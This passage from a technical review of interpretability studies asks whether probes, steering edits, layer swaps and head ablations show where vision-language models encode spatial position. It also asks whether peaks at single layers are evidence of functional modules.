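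In rendered scenes where apparent size was misleading, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 90.8%. The table gives the results for scenes where height was misleading and for photographs where both cues were correct.

| Model | Height misleading, rendered | Height misleading, photographs | Cues right, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8% → 71.4% | 75.0% → 80.6% | 89.2% → 87.9% |
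| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.0% → 84.4% | 69.4% → 77.8% | 89.2% → 86.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4% → 47.0% | 46.5% → 61.8% | 86.2% → 85.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.2% → 48.6% | 54.9% → 53.5% | 84.6% → 84.6% |
| InternVL3-38B | 24.2% → 32.2% | 63.2% → 63.2% | 87.5% → 87.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34.0% → 37.6% | 39.6% → 38.2% | 85.2% → 78.4% |

The results are good evidence that, in the Qwen and LLaVA models, a depth signal in the image tokens can change the answer and isn't just height in the picture. Zou and Marttinen report that the effect depends on the direction and on which tokens they edit. The gains in photographs are much smaller, perhaps because the models were already more accurate there and the probe was less accurate. For photographs, the researchers also had to fit the direction to depths estimated by another model.

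After Gemma-4-12B's first decoder layer, a probe reads the depth order in rendered scenes almost perfectly, yet strengthening this signal hardly changes the model's answers and makes them worse in photographs. The answers may depend on depth encoded in some other form, or they may hardly depend on depth at all. InternVL3-38B's accuracy in photographs changed by less than a tenth of a point, which suggests that the search selected an edit too weak to affect the answers.

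The gains are far larger than the 7% to 9% of answers that Dan's swaps flipped in two of the same models, but the edits had different aims. Zou and Marttinen tuned theirs to recover as many wrong answers as possible, in scenes where the models were often close to guessing. Their probe was right in 99.0% of the scenes with misleading height, so strengthening its reading almost always pushed towards the correct answer. Dan's edits pushed against what the picture showed. It is probably easier to tip an uncertain answer towards evidence that is already there than to push an answer against that evidence.

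### Sufficient but seldom necessary

The other studies mostly run together the two questions that Yang and colleagues test separately, whether the encoded position is sufficient to set an answer and whether it is necessary for a correct one. Both of their edits have the form

h′ = h + αΠ(t − h).

Π keeps only the directions in which the average states for the possible answers differ, and t is a target state. The sufficiency test sets t to the average state for an answer that neither the probe nor the model gave, with α greater than 1. The necessity test sets t to the average state over all answers, with α equal to 1, which erases the difference between answers.

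For example, suppose "left" averages −2 along the relevant direction, "right" averages 2, and an object is at −1.5. The necessity edit moves it to 0. A sufficiency edit towards "right" with α = 1.5 moves it to −1.5 + 1.5 × 3.5 = 3.75, well past the average for "right". The control is a random edit of equal length at right angles to these directions. Wang and Gao's control is similar, but the outcome here is the model's own answer, which isn't fixed in advance by how the edits are constructed.

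Across 18 models, editing the object's image tokens produced the target answer to above/below questions about 37 percentage points more often than the random edit. For left/right and near/far questions, the effect appeared at the name token instead and was 14.8 and 24.4 points, respectively. Editing the image tokens had an effect of about 15 points for the direction an object faces, but less than 2 points for the direction of one of its parts, which is also harder to read from the model.

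The necessity scores were much lower. Erasing the position information lowered accuracy by at most 6.4 points more than the random edit did. When the question first described an imaginary movement of the object, erasing this information at the image tokens lowered accuracy no more than the random edit did, although pushing it still changed answers about above/below by 27.4 points and left/right by 11.3.

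Spare copies of the position could explain this. Suppose the model adds two copies, each −1 for left and +1 for right, and answers according to the sign of the sum. When the object is on the left, the sum is −2. Erasing one copy leaves −1, so the answer stays the same, but setting that copy to 2 gives +1, and the answer flips. A large enough change to either copy can therefore flip the answer, even though the model can answer correctly without that copy. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* gives good reasons to expect such copies in the background tokens and in the order that the decoder works out itself. The edit also erases only linear differences between averages, so a copy in another form would survive it.

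The near/far edits at the name token moved answers the intended way and Dan's edits there never did, but the two kinds of edit weren't equivalent. Yang and colleagues push the token's state towards the average state for an answer such as "near", which may change the result of a comparison the model has already made. Dan changes the encoded depth of each object and leaves the model to compare them. If the model doesn't use the depths encoded at the names for that comparison, only Yang and colleagues' kind of edit would work.

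### Readable layers and influential layers

Researchers often edit the layer where their probe scores best, as Wang and Gao did with layer 12. This can miss the layers where an edit would change the answer, because a probe can still read information after the model has finished using it.

Suppose a model with 36 layers copies positions from the image tokens to the text tokens in layers 13 to 18 and doesn't read the image tokens again. An edit to the image tokens at layer 8 changes what the model copies, but the same edit at layer 20 comes too late to affect the answer. Probing the image tokens doesn't reveal this difference, because the position remains in their residual stream through the last layer.

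Dan's depth swaps in Qwen3-VL-8B fit this pattern. At layer 16 they still raised the log-odds, but by only 0.30 to 0.56 across the two models. At layer 20, none of the depth or position edits to the image tokens changed the log-odds by more than 0.20. An intervention at layer 28, where his probe reads depth best, would probably have had no effect. The drop in effect between layers 12 and 20 suggests roughly when the text tokens collect the information, and depth is readable from the object names by layer 20.

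The task can shift this range. In the pictures of coloured squares, the image tokens still mattered at around layer 23 of 28, much later in relative terms than in Dan's experiment. That makes sense if the model has to choose a place in the row and then return to the image tokens for the colour. It doesn't need this second step to judge whether a statement about depth is true or false.

An intervention can also change answers at layers earlier than those where a probe can read position. Patching two thirds of the image tokens reversed answers from layer 0, whether or not a linear probe could have read the order from the squares' tokens there. Kang and colleagues added the correct spatial IDs, taken from layer 12, to LLaVA's name tokens. Accuracy on synthetic pictures rose most, by 13.4%, when they added the IDs at layer 1, where those tokens can have received little information from the image.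 Adding them at the middle and later layers had little effect.

By the answer token, a model may have already converted position into a choice of answer. Zou and Marttinen gave models two lettered options and probed this token separately for the nearer object and for the letter of the correct option. In rendered scenes, the object probe stayed close to chance, while the letter probe reached 91.3% in Qwen3-VL-8B. In every condition, Yang and colleagues could set the answer by editing the answer token, with an effect 12 to 50 points larger than that of random edits. But an edit this late may replace one answer with another without changing any representation of where the objects are.

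## When a peak at one layer is evidence of a functional module

A functional module for spatial information would have to compute position and matter mainly for spatial answers. A layer can be where a probe decodes position best, or where an edit changes the most answers, without meeting both conditions, and these two peaks often occur at different layers. Several papers nonetheless assign functions to layers, or to parts of layers, mainly because some measure peaks there.

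### What a module claim needs

A module has to be concentrated in a small part of the network. Suppose a researcher disables each of a model's 28 decoder layers in turn and adds up the accuracy lost on spatial questions. If a band of nine layers accounts for 32% of the total loss, the function isn't concentrated there, because nine layers are 32% of the decoder. A share of 80% would be good evidence of concentration.

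The band also has to be specific to position. Disabling it should leave answers about colour mostly intact when the pictures are the same and the questions are similarly difficult. Specificity is a matter of degree, since few parts of a network do only one thing.

Whether the band appears necessary depends on how the researcher disables it. The researcher can omit each layer's update to the hidden state, or replace it with its average over many pictures, which keeps the later layers' inputs closer to normal. Either method removes only that layer's contribution, unlike overwriting the whole hidden state.

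Finally, the result should hold when the question is reworded and when photographs replace rendered scenes, and other models should have a comparable band of layers. A peak in probe accuracy or in a graph-based measure is at most evidence that readable information about position is concentrated at that layer.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they infer a brain area's function from the effects of damage to it. Their standard test is a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs one ability and damage to another area impairs a different one. The invented results below show the same pattern in a VLM answering questions with two options.

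| Layers disabled | Location questions right | Colour questions right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Band A | 60% | 88% |
| Band B | 87% | 58% |

The result for band A alone would be weak evidence, since any damage to the model might lower location scores more than colour scores, perhaps because location questions need more precise information. But damaging band B lowered colour scores by 32 points and location scores by only 3, so location questions being more fragile can't explain both rows.

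Even this pattern doesn't show that band A computes position. Band A could be where the text tokens collect an object's location from the image tokens, and band B where they collect its colour. To test whether band A computes position or only collects it, the researcher could also probe the image tokens with band A disabled. If position can still be decoded from those tokens but the model's answers are wrong, band A probably moves the information rather than computing it.

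### Early visual, middle spatial and late linguistic layers

Wang and Gao propose that the decoder's early layers extract low-level visual features, its middle layers build a spatial understanding of the scene, and its late layers reason in language and produce the answer. They infer this from the dip in the Dirichlet ratio at the middle layers, together with earlier research on circuits and on how models bind features to objects.

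The dip is evidence only about the middle stage. A higher ratio in the early layers means that the objects' image tokens reflect the layout less clearly there. It does not show that those layers are extracting low-level features. The vision encoder has already processed the picture by layer 0, where even depth order was readable in Qwen3-VL-8B.

In Dan's experiments, the models seemed to have stopped using the image tokens by layer 20 of 36. If something similar happens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the layout of its image tokens in the last layers is weak evidence of what happens at the text tokens there.

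The evidence for the middle stage isn't specific to spatial information either, because a classifier identified objects' shapes perfectly at layer 17, the centre of the supposed spatial stage. Wang and Gao also didn't disable any layers, so they didn't test whether any layer is necessary. Their three stages may still be roughly right, but the dip is mainly a reason to run such tests.

### Swapping the picture at one layer

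In *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2025) used a swap to intervene on one layer at a time. They conclude that functions such as counting, reading text and locating objects each depend on two or three decoder layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect on locating an object peaked at layer 18, where the swap succeeded in 100% of cases. The effect on counting peaked at about layer 12, where it succeeded in 87.4%.

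The interpretation depends heavily on what Shi and colleagues swapped. As a model processes its input, it caches two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word of the answer. Attention compares later tokens with the keys to determine how much information to copy from each value. Shi and colleagues ran the model on two pictures that differed in one respect, such as the position of an object on a clean background. They then replaced the image tokens' cached keys and values at one layer with those from the other picture, and let the model generate its answer.

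The swap doesn't spread through the image tokens. Their entries at layer 19 still come from the original picture because the model computed them before the swap. The use of the cache suggests that the model had also finished processing the question by then. If so, the question's tokens keep the information they collected from the original picture. Only the tokens that produce the answer can then receive information from the other picture, and only when they attend to the image tokens at the swapped layer.

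A peak in this experiment therefore marks where the answer tokens get information from the image tokens. Suppose the image tokens contain complete position information at layer 0, the next 17 layers leave it unchanged, and the answer tokens attend to the object only in layer 18. Only the swap at layer 18 would change any answers, and it would change all of them, even though no decoder layer had computed position.

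To test whether the layers before 18 contribute, a researcher could compute layer 18's keys and values from the image tokens' hidden states at an earlier layer, such as layer 5. If the model still located objects correctly, the task would not depend on anything layers 6 to 17 add to the image tokens.

The result for locating objects is strong evidence about reading. The model had to draw a box around the object, and a swap counted as successful only if the new box overlapped the object's place in the other picture with an intersection over union above 0.5. Random damage would rarely produce that. The counting result is weaker evidence because any change in the model's answer qualified as a success, even if the new number didn't match the other picture.

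The two curves also come close to a double dissociation. The researchers report that swapping changed counts only at layers 10 to 17 and 20 to 23, which leaves out layer 18, and that the effect on locating objects was negligible away from its peak. Locations and counts thus seem to reach the answer tokens at different layers, at least in these simple pictures. But swapping changed counts at 12 of the model's 28 layers, so counting doesn't fit the description of two or three layers. The paper also gives inconsistent positions for some functions. Its introduction puts counting in layers 14 to 16, and an illustration uses layer 18 as the example for recognising objects, which the main results place mostly in the first ten layers.

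Matched pairs of pictures are hard to make for ordinary benchmarks, so Shi and colleagues removed the image tokens from all layers after a certain point. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on CV-Bench, which covers counting, spatial relations, depth and distance, and on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs.

| Final layers without image tokens | CV-Bench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
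| 0 | 80.8% | 82.8% |
| 4 | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| 8 | 80.6% | 15.3% |
| 12 | 69.1% | 13.8% |
| 18 | 44.2% | 12.2% |

The first large drop on CV-Bench comes when the removal extends to a group of four layers that includes layer 18, which fits the swapping result. But this method can't produce a double dissociation. Each step removes everything the previous step did, so no step can remove what CV-Bench performance depends on while sparing what TextVQA performance depends on.

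The pattern is less stable in other models. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, removing the image tokens from the last 24 of 40 layers lowered CV-Bench accuracy only from 53.0% to 52.2%. The model may process the image in very early layers, or it may barely use the image for these questions.

Within CV-Bench, accuracy on counting and depth fell sharply as image tokens were removed from more layers, while accuracy on distance and relations held up. Shi and colleagues infer that distance and relation questions depend more on language habits than on the picture. But Cui and colleagues found that flipping the pictures changed most of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to CV-Bench's left/right questions, so the model was using the pictures. For relations, it seems more likely that the model read the picture in earlier layers, and the relation may have passed into the question's tokens before the image tokens were removed.

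### Attention heads that seem to specialise in space

Each layer's attention step has several heads, which work in parallel and can each attend to different tokens. A module could therefore be a set of heads spread across many layers, in which case no single layer would stand out.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for such sets in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*. They had GPT-4.1 break 1,409 questions about pictures into 5,744 smaller ones, and human annotators checked the results. Each smaller question has one of eight labels, such as "math reasoning" or "low-level visual reception". For every head and every label, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict from the head's output whether the model was answering a question with that label. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads reached an accuracy above 90% for any label.

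They then suppressed the 10% of heads with the highest accuracy for each label by multiplying their output by a small factor such as 0.001. With these heads suppressed, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 30.0% of the low-level visual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. They also suppressed the heads for one label while testing questions with another, and found that suppressing the matching heads usually reduced accuracy more. This is partial evidence of a double dissociation, though 18% of the selected heads in this model served more than one function.

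None of this isolates position, because "low-level visual reception" combines position with colour, shape, size and motion. In *Attention in Space*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) fixed this with 3,759 small questions from spatial benchmarks, labelled separately for spatial perception and relational reasoning. They trained one classifier on the outputs of all heads together and used its gradients to score each head's importance. Heads for the two spatial functions were rarer than those for most other functions. Switching off the spatial-perception heads lowered accuracy on spatial-perception questions to 37.9% for InternVL3-2B, 44.7% for Llama-3.2-11B and 57.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

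In both studies, the probe learns to identify the kind of question the model is answering rather than where objects are. The head outputs come from important words in the model's answer, so a head that responds to the words "left" and "right" could score highly for spatial perception without helping to locate an object. Jiang and colleagues checked that the questions for different functions overlap in phrasing and length, but the answers could still differ. They also added the average output of the whole layer to each head's input to the probe, which makes a high score harder to attribute to the head.

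The control in Ma and colleagues' study has a more basic problem. With random heads switched off, they report accuracies of 61.37% for InternVL3-2B, 74.95% for Llama-3.2-11B and 80.04% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the paper gives the same figures elsewhere for the unmodified models. Switching off random heads is very unlikely to leave all three accuracies unchanged to two decimal places, so the control rows probably contain the wrong numbers. Switching off the spatial heads still lowers accuracy well below that of the intact models, but without a working control it's unclear how much of the loss comes from switching off heads in general.

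The size of the effect on other benchmarks also suggests general damage. In VSR, for example, models judge whether a statement about a picture is true or false. With the spatial heads switched off, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 21.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 65.8% to 17.9% in Llama-3.2-11B. A model that had lost only its ability to locate objects could still get about 50% right by guessing. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models often failed to give a usable answer. All four benchmarks in this test are spatial, so the results can't show whether accuracy on questions about colour would also have dropped sharply.

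Ma and colleagues also report that they can activate "latent" spatial heads by marking objects in the picture with boxes and masks. This raised InternVL3-2B's accuracy on spatial perception from 61.4% to 71.8%. But boxes show the model directly where the objects are, so accuracy could improve without any change in what the heads do.

The effects Jiang and colleagues found vary a great deal between models. When they switched off the heads for high-level vision, accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs that require outside knowledge, fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the 7B version it stayed at 55%, and in InternVL3-8B it rose from 51% to 53%. It's hard to see how all these models could share the same functional organisation if switching off these heads has such different effects.

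### Stages whose lengths differ between models

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, also divide the decoder into stages. They showed models photographs of dogs and always asked whether the image showed an animal. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to read the dog's breed from the answer token. They then changed the question and retested the same probes. They interpret a drop in accuracy at a layer as evidence that the layer is sensitive to that kind of change.

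Replacing "show" with "feature" barely mattered in the first layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B but lowered accuracy by about 40% at layer 13. In later layers accuracy recovered. Asking about a plane instead of an animal, which changes the correct answer from yes to no, caused a drop that lasted to the end. A third change asked for "1" or "0" in place of "yes" or "no". Yu and Lee used it to separate the layers that reach a decision from those that put it into the required format. They infer four stages:

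| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B, 32 layers | Qwen2-VL-7B, 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in the picture | 1–4 | 1 |
| Combining it with the question's wording | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Reaching a decision | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Formatting the answer | 16–32 | 21–28 |

The stages occur in the same order in both models, but the decision stage takes up about an eighth of LLaVA's layers and more than a third of Qwen's. By this division, a layer at the same relative depth as Wang and Gao's layer 17 would contribute to the decision in Qwen2-VL but would already be formatting the answer in LLaVA-1.5. The term "the middle layers" is therefore too imprecise to identify a module that is supposed to exist in both models.

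Yu and Lee attribute the difference to the architecture of the underlying language model. A second LLaVA model, with a different LLaMA-based language model and more image tokens, had much the same stages as the first, which is reasonable evidence that those changes don't matter much. But they tested only one Qwen model, which also differs in its training, so they can't single out its architecture as the cause.

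The evidence for these stages is indirect. A change of wording can alter the answer token at layer 5 and stay in the running sum, so low probe accuracy at layer 13 doesn't mean that layer 13 processes the wording. The probe was also used to identify breeds rather than positions. Answering whether a picture shows an animal requires no comparison between objects, and a question about which of two objects is nearer may well be processed at different layers.

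### Fine-tuning the middle layers

The best argument for a special role of the middle layers comes from Wang and Gao's training experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on questions about their synthetic scenes, using LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The loss was

L = L_answer + λR,

where L_answer penalises wrong answers, R is a version of the Dirichlet ratio, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They calculated R after projecting out colour and shape, and by default averaged it over five neighbouring layers.

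One comparison used the same penalty, but with weights based on the objects' distances in the picture instead of in the scene. Another trained the model to write out the objects' coordinates as text. The researchers evaluated all versions on VSI-Bench and on MindCube, which tests whether a model can work out a layout from a few partial views. The figures are averages over four training runs.

| Training | Qwen, VSI-Bench | Qwen, MindCube | InternVL, VSI-Bench | InternVL, MindCube |
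|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 29.3% | 41.3% | 36.7% | 45.2% |
| Penalty on picture distances | 28.7% | 39.8% | 36.5% | 44.7% |
| Coordinates as text | 28.8% | 38.5% | 36.0% | 43.1% |
| Penalty on scene distances | 35.6% | 48.3% | 42.4% | 51.7% |

The picture-distance version makes this a much better experiment than a simple comparison with and without a penalty. If any pressure towards smoother hidden states helped, both penalties should have worked. Only the one based on the scene did, which suggests that the three-dimensional layout matters. (If Wang and Gao tuned the strength of only the scene penalty, the comparison would favour it somewhat.)

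However, the gains extend beyond layout. On VSI-Bench, Qwen's accuracy rose by 12.1 percentage points on easy direction questions and 9.4 on distances in metres, but also by 5.0 on object size and 4.2 on the order in which objects appear in the video. The last two have little to do with which objects are neighbours. The results also don't include the original models, so part of the gain could come from limiting harm done by the fine-tuning. Qwen's accuracy on counting objects was about 7% in every version.

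For InternVL, even the gain on relative distance is doubtful. The paper lists an increase from 26.5% to 33.4% but prints the change as a fall of 0.2 points. The 33.4% is 7.3 points above the questions-only result for hard direction questions, the same as the gain printed for them. The figure therefore probably belongs in that column, which would mean that the penalty didn't help InternVL judge which objects are closest.

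The paper also gives inconsistent values for the best penalty strength for Qwen. In the main text, a strength of 0.3 gives 29.5%, almost no gain, and a strength of 3 gives the headline 35.6%. According to the appendix, the headline result used 0.3. The main text's figures might come from a version that applied the penalty at only one layer, but then two different versions must have reached exactly 35.6%.

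The main limitation of this experiment as evidence for a module is that every version trained the same nine middle layers of each model, so it compares training targets but doesn't test whether the location matters. Applying the scene penalty to layers 3 to 11, or to the last nine, might have worked just as well.

Shi and colleagues did compare locations, though without a layout penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models on spatial questions, training either the layers where swapping had changed counts or all the other layers. In the 7B model, training the counting layers raised CV-Bench accuracy from 82.1% to 85.0%, while training the others raised it to 82.7%. In the 3B model, the choice of layers made little difference, with accuracy rising from 75.0% to 83.5% for the counting layers and to 82.0% for the others.

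The counting layers of the 7B model don't include layer 18, where the model reads locations. The version that trained the counting layers was more successful, reaching 91.0% on depth questions, compared with 88.1% for the version that trained the other layers, including layer 18. If spatial ability were best trained at the layer that matters most for locating objects, the version that trained layer 18 should have done better. The study gives no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that successful training reveals a module's location.

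### Finding a function and changing it

Research on facts in text-only models raised the same doubt earlier. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, a 28-layer language model, and 652 facts it knew. They used causal tracing to locate each fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original states in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns. If the probability rises to 0.462, restoring those states has recovered half of the loss.

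Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer, and found that edits worked no better where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for such edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

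This is partly because the edits achieved over 96% of the possible change on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The high success rate also weakens claims about modules. If an edit at almost any layer can override a fact, then success at one layer is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact. Hase and colleagues found a closer relation between tracing and edit success when they made the editing task resemble the tracing procedure, but even then the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

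Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar result with attention heads. They used probes to find the 16 heads, out of 1,024 in the language model Alpaca-7B, that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Steering these heads made the model more truthful, while steering 16 random heads had much less effect. By the usual standards, this would count as good evidence that the selected heads are special.

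They then replaced the standard steering vectors with edits optimised by training, and editing random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones. They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these, none with a high probe score, worked about as well as an edit to the whole model.

The first comparison had favoured the selected heads because the steering vectors came from the same hidden states as the probes. If a probe can't separate true from false at a head, a vector computed from that head's states is mostly noise, even if some other vector would work there. Jiang and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues, strengthen their functional heads with much the same kind of steering, so the improvements they report are weak evidence of specialisation. Wang and Gao's training is closer to the optimised edits, which Wang and Veitch found could succeed in many places.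 Wang and Veitch's result doesn't cover removal, though, because inducing truthfulness at a random head doesn't show that the model needs that head to be truthful.

Later work suggests the relation between locating and editing depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the tracing effect and the success of edits rose and fell together across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect weakened. These figures compare averages for whole layers, whereas the −0.13 in GPT-J compares individual facts at one layer, so the 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues.

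*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studies edits meant to correct the mistakes of language-model agents. Across five model families, no low-compute measurement taken before training predicted whether a localised edit would work better than training the model to imitate corrections. The paper suggests that which method works better depends partly on how far later layers can absorb a change made in the middle of the network.

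Such compensation can also hide a real module. Suppose bands A and B can each compute an object's position without the other. Disabling A lowers accuracy from 90% to 89%, disabling B lowers it to 88%, and disabling both lowers it to 55%. A researcher who tested one band at a time would conclude that neither matters. This could realistically happen in VLMs, since the decoder seems to have a backup for the encoder's left-right signal. A small effect from disabling one band is therefore weak evidence against a module unless the researcher has also disabled the likely backups.
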